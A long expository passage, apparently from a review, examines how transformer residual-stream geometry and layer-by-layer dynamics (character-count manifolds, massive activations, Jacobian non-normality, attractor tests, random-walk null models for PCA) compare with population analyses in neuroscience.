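Intrinsic and linear dimension can move in opposite directions. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models represent spans of time. In five of them, the local intrinsic dimension fell with depth while the effective rank of the whole cloud of points, a linear measure, rose. The figure of about ten from Cheng and colleagues is an intrinsic dimension, so it is not comparable with the 1,000 linear dimensions of the mouse visual cortex.

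### Counting characters along a curve

An estimate of dimension does not show what the dimensions are for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked this out for how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens, which don't explicitly give their length in characters. To put a line break in the right place, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and allow for the length of the next word.

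The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model placed line breaks correctly with high probability. The researchers then took the residual stream after an early layer and averaged the vectors of all tokens that ended at the same character position in a line, which gave one average for each position from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages formed a single twisting curve, ordered by character position. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of about six.

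A linear regression also predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so an accurate linear readout is poor evidence that a representation is straight.

The 95% is a share of the variance among averages, and averaging removes nearly everything about the text except the character count. The six dimensions might account for only a small part of the layer's total variance, in which case PCA on the raw activations could miss them. Gurnee and colleagues knew to average by character count because they had first used a dictionary, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features chosen from ten million. Ten of those features responded to the character count, each over its own range.

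The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, either the line would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would use dimensions the model needs for other things. A curve bent through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinct at a moderate length. It also ripples, so the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again. They obtained the same ripples by compressing an idealised 150-dimensional circle into five dimensions. Ripples in a brain recording would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because fitting many values into a few dimensions can produce them on its own.

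The bend also lets the model compare two counts. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which is the inner product of one vector computed from the current token and another computed from the earlier one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the counts lie on a circle. The current count i is (cos θi, sin θi), and the line width k, which the model stores at the previous line break, is (cos θk, sin θk). If the head's weights rotate the first vector by an angle θε, the score becomes

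score = cos(θ(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With 2 degrees per character, a width of 60 and ε = 5, the score is 1 at character 55 and 0.5 at character 25. On a straight line the score would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak where the two nearly match.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights perform this rotation. One such head gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their summed output separates the two cases. About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without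 one about 91% of the time.

When the researchers set the count dimensions to zero, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions. In a more precise test, they took a prompt at character 42, subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. The model's line-break prediction changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six dimensions. They also inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes and which they had seen the counting heads attend to. This disrupted the line-break prediction, while most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects.

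These tests show that the model uses the curve. Churchland, Gallego and their colleagues had no comparable evidence that the motor cortex uses the activity modes they found, because they recorded the modes without manipulating them.

The parallel with the brain is looser. Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten count features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location, and the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. The count features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. The researchers call these parallels suggestive and imperfect. They compared the features with published descriptions of cells, not with recordings. A place cell is a physical part of the brain, while a dictionary feature comes from the second network,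 although dictionaries of different sizes yielded very similar features. The model and the brain can be described in similar terms, but the causal account covers only the model.

### Curves that matter and curves that do not

Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found similar curves for quantities that a model has to infer, unlike the character count, which is a fact about the text. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After several hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the true distribution, with the right mean and spread. They call the model's distribution a belief, in a purely statistical sense. When they changed only the mean, the average vectors in a late layer traced a curve. Changing only the spread produced a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

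They tested the curve by pushing activations from one mean to another. Moving them in a straight line shifted the model's predicted mean but also increased its predicted spread. Moving them along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread nearly constant. They also switched the distribution partway through a list and tracked the vector over the following tokens. The predicted mean adjusted quickly and the predicted spread more slowly.

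Adding a shift along one of the two curves to a shift along the other gave good predictions near the starting point but poor ones far from it. An independent replication reproduced the curves and the steering result, but one set of similarity values was well below the published one, even with the original code. The original work also reported that the dimension of a set of probes fell sharply in the final layer. That drop disappeared when the probes were trained with a different optimiser, so it came at least partly from the probes.

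Curvature mattered much less for time horizons. Gupta and Shenk used prompts with horizons from one day to 500 years and found that position along a single direction tracked the logarithm of the horizon, with an average R² above 0.9 in every model. In the early layers, the path through the horizons was more than 1.5 times as long as the straight line between its ends, but in the middle layers it was nearly straight. They compared straight and curved steering in 14 combinations of model and prompt type, and curved steering did better in only three. They judged steering by how natural the steered states were and did not examine the text the models then wrote.

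Only an intervention can therefore show whether a curved manifold in a plot affects the model's computation. Directions are also hard to interpret. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A label such as "the direction for time" may thus hold only over a limited range of strengths.

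### Why the largest directions can mislead

In both the counting and the belief studies, the researchers chose a variable and averaged over everything else. PCA on raw activations may give very different results, because a few units can have far larger values than the rest.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the most extreme values "massive activations". In Llama 2 7B, a couple of units reach values above 1,000, while a typical value is about 0.2. Massive activations appear mainly at the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and stay nearly the same across texts.

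Suppose that one unit has the value 1,000 at first tokens, which make up one in every hundred tokens, and zero elsewhere. Its variance is 9,900. If the other 4,095 units have a variance of 0.1 each, they add about 410, so the single unit accounts for 96% of the total variance. The participation ratio would be close to 1. The residual stream would look almost one-dimensional, but its one mode would only distinguish first tokens from all others.

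Other outlier units are large throughout a text, and they distort the leading component in a different way. Suppose two units vary like the pair of neurons in the first section's example, with variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a leading component in which both rise together. Making the second unit 100 times larger without changing the correlation raises its variance to 10,000 and the covariance to 80. The leading component then points within half a degree of the second unit's axis and holds more than 99.99% of the variance. The units are as closely related as before, but the result no longer shows the mode in which they rise together.

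Cheng and colleagues avoided the first-token problem by using only last tokens. An outlier unit that varies from text to text could still affect their estimates, which depend on distances. The analyst can also divide each unit by its standard deviation, but the result then depends on the stream's particular axes.

Low variance does not make a direction unimportant either. Guda found that the direction of the token a model predicts lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so these angles are less striking than Guda considers them. They put the predicted token's direction slightly closer to the main axes than chance would. Still, the angles are large enough that PCA would not single out this direction, even though the direction helps to determine the next word.

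The high-variance directions can also affect what a model writes. Guda scrambled a few of them at every step while models wrote a continuation, and the text departed from the original after about one token on average. With 12 random directions scrambled instead, the text departed after about 23 tokens. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because random directions carry much less of the variation, so scrambling them changes the vector less.

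An arousal mode in a brain recording and a first-token mode in a residual stream could have similar shares of variance and participation ratios even if both were mostly unrelated to the content of a sentence.

### What training does to the choice of axes

Outlier units are odd because nothing gives one unit a special role. As the first section noted, rotating the whole stream along with its matrices would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If R is the rotation, every layer writes Rh instead of h, and every matrix W that reads the stream becomes WRᵀ. Each layer then receives what it received before, because WRᵀRh = Wh.

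Training can still favor particular coordinates despite this freedom. According to Guda, Elhage and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few fixed coordinates of trained models develop different statistics from the rest, which they call a privileged basis. The researcher Caples recounts that they ruled out several causes and were left with Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Adam scales the step for each coordinate separately, according to the size of that coordinate's recent gradients. On the first step, this reduces each coordinate's gradient to roughly its sign. A gradient of (3, 0) gives a step of (1, 0), in units of the learning rate. Rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about (2.1, 2.1) and gives a step of (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in both cases.

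Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of axes, even though the architecture does not. This makes Adam a plausible cause, but the example does not explain why particular units grow so large. Elhage and colleagues did not present Adam as the full explanation.

The outlier's direction dominates PCA whichever axes the analyst uses, so working with directions instead of units does not remove the problem. To compare a model with a brain, the analyst has to decide whether to include that direction.

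### Do single neurons have one job?

Artificial neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward network in each layer, do have natural axes. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron's input separately, so rotating the inputs would change the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

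In late 2026 several groups challenged the view, long held by most researchers, that single neurons are too muddled to study because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

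In a companion test on a related model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network that the model had selected for each token. The prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. It adds the name John in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

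A model may still need many neurons per token despite these results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models store extra features in the residual stream along nearly perpendicular directions, but that doing the same in the MLP neurons that write to it would create too much interference. If so, a single neuron can have a clear role even though a single unit of the stream has none.

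Churchland and colleagues turned to populations of neurons partly because single cells in the motor cortex looked disorderly. If most artificial neurons have one main role, that reason applies only weakly to language models, but there are still good reasons to describe them at the population level. Gurnee and colleagues could describe each of the ten count features separately, but the curve gave a much simpler account of how the attention heads compare two counts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of them related to that fact. A residual-stream mode may be the sum of contributions from many neurons, and a researcher who matched it to a brain mode would still have to find out which neurons write to it and which parts of the model read it.

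## Does the residual stream move through layers as a neural population moves through time?

Churchland and colleagues modelled motor cortex activity during a reach with an equation that uses the neural population's current state to predict how it will change next. A transformer's update has much the same form if depth replaces time. Several researchers have therefore treated the residual stream as a path through its state space and looked for the rotations and attractors that neuroscientists describe in brain recordings.

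### A path of 64 steps

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 short passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only the vector of each passage's last token, measured before attention and before the feed-forward network in every layer. This gave a path of 64 "sublayers" per passage.

Across passages, the correlation between a unit's activations at consecutive sublayers was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. This continuity follows from the residual stream being a running sum. If what a layer adds to a unit is independent of the unit's current value and has half its variance, the correlation between the old and new values is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. Fernando and Guitchounts call the continuity unexpected because the stream's axes are arbitrary, but the same calculation works along any axis.

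The vectors grew longer with depth, as did the steps between sublayers in the last third of the model. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, fell sharply in the early layers even as the correlations rose. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that relations between layers become simpler and more linear. The fall coincided with the growth in activations, which may have affected the estimate of mutual information.

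To look for rotations, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change from sublayer to sublayer. A swinging pendulum traces a loop in such a plot. The units' paths made 10.74 turns on average, or about one every six sublayers, and roughly none when the researchers shuffled the sublayers. The loops often widened with depth. They compare the loops to unstable periodic orbits, closed paths that a system leaves after even a small disturbance.

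However many turns chance would produce (see the next section), these turns differ from the rotations in the motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues found rotations in planes spanned by patterns across the whole population, whereas each plot here shows a single unit against its own rate of change. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews about 200 papers and lists no study of periodic orbits across layers.

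Fernando and Guitchounts also looked at the whole vector. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compressed each vector into two numbers and then reconstructed it. In this two-dimensional space, the average path curved at first and then straightened, with longer and longer steps. PCA needed fewer components for late layers than for early ones. However, the researchers pooled all the layers before applying PCA, so the late layers, which had larger vectors, most influenced which components it found.

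### Pushing the vector off its path

For the grid test mentioned in the first section, Fernando and Guitchounts "teleported" the vector while the model processed a single prompt, the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the vector with

x = μ + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2,

where μ is the average vector over all passages and layers, v_1 and v_2 are the two leading principal components, and z_1 and z_2 give the position on the grid. They then plotted the movement over the next 12 sublayers.

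This replacement sets every direction except two to its average, which erases most of the vector's information about the prompt. The result therefore shows where a vector goes when it has little of that information left. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model might react differently to subtler changes.

The paper is inconsistent about where the vector recovers. In its results, vectors teleported at layer 0 often ended far from the normal path, and those teleported at layer 31 did even worse. Recovery was more robust at layers 7, 15 and 23. Yet the abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, and the discussion describes self-correction as most robust there. The two researchers also acknowledge that the displaced paths do not return to the normal one within the 64 sublayers. The test supports a partial pull within one plane, for one prompt, but it does not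 show an attractor.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) ran a gentler test in the same model, adding a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the stream instead of replacing the stream's contents. Over the following layers, the disturbed stream came to point in nearly the same direction as the undisturbed one. Growth in the length of the stream's vector could cause this by itself. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but if the longer vector grows to length 100 and the added one stays the same, the angle falls to 0.6 degrees.

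The researchers also found that the disturbance shrank along the direction in which they had applied it, which growth cannot explain. But when they disturbed one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could still identify the sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, predictions they read from the stream at intermediate layers were right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. The original disturbance faded, while information about it reached the final token and became easier to read. If the whole stream had returned to its old path, the model could not have identified the sentence more often than chance.

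*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of image-processing transformers, points out that a vector whose length keeps increasing cannot settle at a point, though its direction can converge. The paper found that directions did converge in the models it examined. Vectors in Llama also grow, so a claim about attractors there would have to be about directions too.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tested much smaller disturbances, made at the input of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. A second model behaved the same way. These results need not contradict the teleport test, because the disturbances differ greatly in size. But the contraction occurred in yet another part of the network, so there is no agreed set of layers that pulls a disturbed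 stream back.

### How a small change travels

The Jacobian fully describes how a layer responds to very small changes in its input. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 WikiText passages. They also analysed OLMo before training, as a null model with the same architecture.

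A matrix stretches some input directions more than others and maps each to an output direction. Self-alignment measures how much the 64 input directions stretched most overlap with their 64 output directions. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. An early layer therefore turns a change along one set of directions into a change along another, while a late layer mostly stretches or shrinks changes without redirecting them.

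The late layers look symmetric largely because they pass on more of what they receive. Every Jacobian includes the identity matrix, and when Fernando and Guitchounts removed it, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, so the result does not show that late layers compute something more symmetric. The layer's own contribution, relative to the whole Jacobian, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. The untrained OLMo was already nearly symmetric in its middle and late layers, and training made the early and middle layers less symmetric.

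The paper describes the early layers as dominated by rotation. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each of which combines a rotation with stretching or shrinking, but a large random matrix has about the same share. Low self-alignment does not measure rotation either, because it indicates a matrix that is not normal (defined below), and a matrix that only rotates is normal.

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a change at the first layer affects the final vector. In Llama, the last layer's Jacobian had an effective rank of about 436, but the product of all 32 had an effective rank of 6.7. The full product's effective rank was 5.9 in Gemma, and in OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. OLMo's drop is about eightfold, although the paper calls it two orders of magnitude. The true drop may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512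 directions, which capped the untrained model's measured effective rank at 512.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, but their measure, effective rank, does not support such a strong claim. A low effective rank means that the network amplifies a few directions far more than the rest. For example, if a network amplified changes 100-fold along seven directions and passed on changes along the other 4,089 at their original size, its effective rank would be about 12, although nothing would be lost.

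The figure of 6.7 also concerns sensitivity, not how activations vary between texts, so it is not comparable with the 12 modes that Gallego and colleagues found in the motor cortex. To make a comparable measurement in the brain, researchers would have to disturb a neural population in many directions and record how each disturbance spread.

### Amplification that eigenvalues do not show

Fernando and Guitchounts trace the narrowing to non-normality. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If all the eigenvalues of a normal matrix are smaller than 1 in size, every input shrinks. A non-normal matrix can behave differently:

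| | First direction in | Second direction in |
|---|---|---|
| First direction out | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second direction out | 0 | 0.5 |

The matrix turns the input (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5 and so suggest that everything halves at each step. The growth comes from the entry of 10, which carries activity from the second direction into the first, and no entry carries it back. If the same matrix acts repeatedly, the vector eventually shrinks after this initial growth.

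Any square matrix can be put into a triangular form, called the Schur form, by choosing suitable perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues are on the diagonal and the non-normal part is above the diagonal. Fernando and Guitchounts put each layer's average Jacobian into this form, multiplied the non-normal part by a factor between 0 and 2, and recalculated the end-to-end effective rank.

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
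|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The factor made almost no difference in the untrained OLMo. The researchers also replaced the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size, which raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in the trained OLMo. The narrowing therefore depends on the particular structure that training produced.

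Removing the non-normal part brought OLMo close to its untrained value of 326. Llama reached only 45, so its eigenvalues must account for some of the narrowing. The experiment altered the matrices, not the running model. It explains why the product of the matrices has a low effective rank, but it doesn't show what the model would output without its non-normality, so it doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that this structure is central to the stream's computations.

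A more serious limitation of these Jacobians is that Fernando and Guitchounts took each last token's vector from a full passage but passed it through an isolated copy of each layer, with no other tokens present. An attention head divides its attention among the available tokens, so a single token always receives all of it. The calculation therefore leaves out the influence of other tokens and any effect of a disturbance on where the head attends.

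This missing part may be large. Jaca and colleagues estimated how strongly attention can amplify a disturbance spread over a whole sequence. The maximum amplification was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so it would about double from 100 tokens to 400. The effective rank of 6.7 is for a token processed without the rest of its sentence, and could be quite different with the sentence present.

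Farid included other tokens, using 16-token contexts, but measured only the strongest amplification and used two small Pythia models. Training made every layer amplify disturbances more. Amplification across the whole stack changed much less, because the directions that one layer amplified most became less aligned with those of the next. Fernando and Guitchounts likewise found that in Llama a layer's leading output directions overlapped with the next layer's leading input directions about as much as expected by chance.

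Their 2026 paper also links these dynamics to groups of units whose activations correlate, somewhat as neuroscientists link brain activity to networks of regions. The groups accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size, even before training. During training, units with correlations spread across several groups came to receive more amplification than units tied to one group. In OLMo, this difference was detectable in none of the 32 layers at the start of training and in 24 at the end.

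### Curved and converging paths

Pandey and colleagues measured the path's curvature instead of its stability. They gave 150 short prompts to three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They defined curvature as the angle between one step of the path and the next, which is zero for a straight path and about 90 degrees for unrelated steps in a high-dimensional space.

Multi-step reasoning prompts produced average angles of 41 to 48 degrees, depending on the model. Minor changes of wording, such as from "cat" to "a cat", produced angles of 15 to 18 degrees. The difference almost disappeared in untrained models. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects how much computation a task demands. But the prompts may also differ in length and vocabulary, so the result would be more convincing if reasoning prompts still produced larger angles than simple prompts matched on both.

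They also report that prompts about the same kind of thing, such as animals, converge in the middle and late layers, which they call "consistent with attractor-like dynamics". Their convergence index is

average distance to prompts in other categories − average distance within the category.

The index peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 with shuffled labels. The middle and late layers clearly separate the categories. But a high index doesn't show that paths converge, as they would toward an attractor, because the index also rises if the categories move apart while each stays as spread out as before. For example, if distances within a category remain at 0.3 and distances between categories grow from 0.3 to 0.7, the index rises from 0 to 0.4.

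In a third result, the distance between the vectors for two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" reportedly grew 5.6-fold across GPT-2's layers. But the caption of the corresponding plot gives 6.5-fold and attributes it to "mock data", so this result deserves little weight until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

### One linear rule for all the layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, come closest to the equation that Churchland and colleagues fitted to the motor cortex. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system with a linear rule, usually by first converting its state into many new quantities. The simple version they settled on, dynamic mode decomposition, works with the vectors themselves. It finds the single matrix A for which

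h(l+1) ≈ A h(l)

fits best over all layers and prompts at once. Each eigenvector of A is a mode, and the rule multiplies its strength by a fixed number at every layer. A mode with a multiplier of 0.9 would fall to about 35% of its strength after ten layers. PCA modes, by contrast, describe how vectors vary and contain no rule for the next step.

The researchers used exam questions on 57 subjects and fitted a separate matrix for each subject in seven models. In Qwen2.5-3B, a matrix accounted for about 99% of the next vector throughout the middle layers, but it failed completely at the first step and accounted for 73% at the last.

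The figure is high largely because the residual stream is a running sum. On five subjects, the matrix's average error was 19.0% of the next vector's length. Copying the previous vector gave an error of 24.5%, so the matrix's error was about a fifth lower. The paper calculates the explained share as 1 minus the squared error, and by that formula copying alone would score 94%.

Kayal and Dashti also gave the matrix the true vector at every layer, so its errors could not build up. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* trained three reusable blocks to imitate all the layers of an image model. Blocks trained only to predict one step ahead from the true vector classified 3.9% of images correctly. Training them on their own earlier outputs as well raised this to 72.7%, and further changes raised it to 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original model. A matrix that predicts single steps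 well might likewise drift far from the real path if it had to work from its own predictions.

The modes do carry information about the subject. Kayal and Dashti represented each subject by its 50 leading modes and found that its nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. One or two dominant modes were not enough to find subjects with similar meanings. A single mode hardly helped, and most of the improvement came with the first ten.

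Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the modes with simpler descriptions, such as a subject's average vector. The subject may be just as evident from where the vectors are as from how they move. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses both position and movement, because it found that movement from layer to layer does not by itself determine what the model is computing. Kayal and Dashti also did not alter any modes, so the model may not use them.

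### Depth, token order and time

A single matrix that describes every step has a different interpretation in each system. The connections among motor-cortex neurons change little during a reach, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that the circuit follows one rule throughout the movement, apart from the inputs it receives. A transformer has different weights in every layer, so a single matrix for all layers averages many different operations and need not match what any part of the model does.

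The layers may be less different than their separate weights suggest. In the image model, three blocks could reproduce most of the full stack's performance. Swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while swapping them between groups destroyed it. But the blocks worked better when the researchers also gave each one its depth in the network as an input, so the update rule still depended partly on depth. A similar experiment on a language model would show whether its layers repeat in the same way.

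An attractor is defined by where a system ends up in the long run, but a forward pass (one run through all the layers) ends after relatively few steps. Farid argues that concepts such as attractors therefore need finite-time versions. If every layer reduced a disturbance by 5%, about 19% of it would remain after 32 layers, and an observer could not easily tell whether the stream was returning slowly to its path or had settled on a new one nearby.

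A single token's vector does not evolve independently either, because attention connects it to the other tokens. In a simplified mathematical model, attention makes the tokens' vectors point in increasingly similar directions as they pass through the layers. Farid tested this in GPT-2 by averaging the directions of all tokens, which gives a vector of length 1 if they are all the same. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the simplified model predicts. In the trained network, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The simplified model therefore describes the untrained network much better than the trained one.

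Token order, like layer order, could play the role of time. Jaca and colleagues use "vertical" for one token's path through the layers and "horizontal" for the path that the newest token's vector takes at a fixed layer as the text grows. The two paths differ in most of the properties that define time in a neural population.

| | Vertical: layer to layer | Horizontal: token to token | Neural population over time |
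|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Different weights at each step | Same weights at each step | Same connections, changing slowly |
| Number of steps | Fixed by the architecture | Grows with the text | No fixed end |
| New input | None, apart from other tokens' vectors | One token per step | Continuous |
| Record of the past | The running sum | Stored results for earlier tokens | Current activity and connections |

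The horizontal path resembles biological time more closely because the same network acts at every step and new input keeps arriving, but the match is still not close. A transformer can directly use what it computed for any earlier token in its context, whereas a brain has to carry the past in its present activity or in changed connections. The vector at one layer is therefore only part of the state that determines the next one.

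Jaca and colleagues followed horizontal paths while a model generated text from almost identical inputs, always choosing the most probable token. As long as the model chose the same tokens in two runs, their vectors tended to move closer together. Once the tokens differed, the vectors jumped apart, and each new token was then fed back into the model. The researchers interpret this sensitivity to small differences in input as a sign of chaos, although the divergence generally did not fit the usual smooth exponential curve well.

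In most comparisons with brain recordings, the model reads the same fixed text that a person hears or reads, so its own outputs cannot make two runs diverge. These comparisons depend on how each incoming word changes the residual stream, which experiments on the path through the layers cannot show. Depth may still correspond to the order in which the brain processes a word, but researchers have to establish this from brain timing data, not from the shape of that path.

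## Which of these patterns would chance or the analysis itself produce?

Researchers have found smooth curves, loops and low-dimensional structure in the residual stream, and have often interpreted them the way neuroscientists interpret similar patterns in the brain. But some of these patterns also appear in data that no organised process produced. In several cases researchers can calculate how strong a pattern would be by chance, and the result can be very close to what they measured.

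### A random walk looks low-dimensional

Suppose that a point in a space with thousands of axes takes many steps, each in a random direction. Nothing confines the point to a plane or makes one direction more likely than another, yet PCA finds strong structure in its path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that component k of a long walk accounts for a share of about

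6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first three components hold 61%, 15% and 7%, and the first 12 hold about 95%. The participation ratio of such a path is 2.5, however many axes the space has.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the steps of a random walk neither repeat nor undo one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on the distances between points, so every such walk yields nearly the same result.

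The shares follow from the harmonics that the second section described for a row of brain regions. Here the row consists of the n points of the walk, each connected to the next. Its harmonics are cosines, with

λ_k = 2 − 2cos(πk/n) ≈ (πk/n)².

Component k follows the cosine cos(πkt/n) along the walk, and its variance is proportional to 1/λ_k, or about 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so dividing each component's variance by the total gives the formula above. The approximation already works for 64 points, the length of the paths that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama.

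The components look orderly too. The first moves smoothly from one extreme to the other, while the second falls and then rises. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, the components followed the predicted cosines almost exactly.

The residual stream is also a running sum of sublayer updates. If those updates were unrelated and about equally long, the first three principal components of one token's path would explain the same 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) call Llama's dynamics "remarkably low-dimensional" and show an average path that curves in two dimensions. A random walk would also give a curved path in few dimensions.

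The percentages apply to a single path or an average path, but Fernando and Guitchounts pooled the paths of 1,000 passages before applying PCA. Ten unrelated random walks would each occupy different directions, so if each were centred on its own average before pooling, the leading component would hold about 6% of the variance instead of 61%. Real passages fall between these cases because a layer's updates to different passages are partly alike. A fair null model for pooled data has to keep that similarity. One way to do this is to apply the same random rotation to all the updates from a given sublayer, choose a new rotation for the next sublayer, and add the updates up again. This preserves the length of every update and the similarity between passages, but removes any relation between sublayers.

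Real updates also tend to continue in the same direction. Successive independent steps would be about 90 degrees apart, but Pandey and colleagues measured average angles of 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed walks with momentum, in which each step retains a fraction of the previous one. That fraction is about 0.7 for an angle of 45 degrees. Momentum shifts variance in short walks towards the leading components, and a constant drift adds a strong first component. A path can therefore have more than 61% of its variance in the first component simply because its steps tend to point the same way.

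PCA is not a good way to detect attractors either. Consider a walk with a weak pull towards a centre,

x_t = (1 − α) x_(t−1) + random step.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk with a pull of strength α toward a centre behaves like a free walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. With a pull of 1% per step, that is about 50 steps, most of the length of a path through Llama. After that, the point wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the centre, where the pull balances the outward effect of the random steps. A disturbance test could reveal such a pull much sooner than the shape of the path could.

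A process can resemble a random walk without being random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of an image classifier during training, and the variances resembled those of a random walk with a large drift. Yet the network was learning, and it eventually classified about 71% of test images correctly. Similarly, if the residual stream matches the random walk, this analysis provides no evidence of organised dynamics, but it does not show that the layers act at random.

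An analyst can avoid much of the problem by applying PCA to the updates instead of their running sum, since the steps of a random walk have no strong components. Kato and colleagues similarly used rates of change for their worm recordings. But calcium signals are smooth enough that even their rates of change are related from one moment to the next, so the analysis still needs a null model.

### Any signal circles its own slope

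The way the activations were plotted is a simpler explanation for the loops in Llama's individual units. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's activation on the horizontal axis and its slope across sublayers on the vertical axis. Above the horizontal axis the slope is positive, so the activation is rising and the point moves right, while below the axis it moves left. Any signal that rises and falls, such as outdoor temperature, therefore travels clockwise on this kind of plot.

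The expected number of turns depends on how irregular the signal is. Fernando and Guitchounts counted turns by adding up changes in the direction of travel from one sublayer to the next. If a unit receives independent updates u of equal variance, and the analyst computes slopes from the sublayers on either side, the direction of travel at sublayer l is

(u_l, (u_(l+1) − u_(l−1)) / 2).

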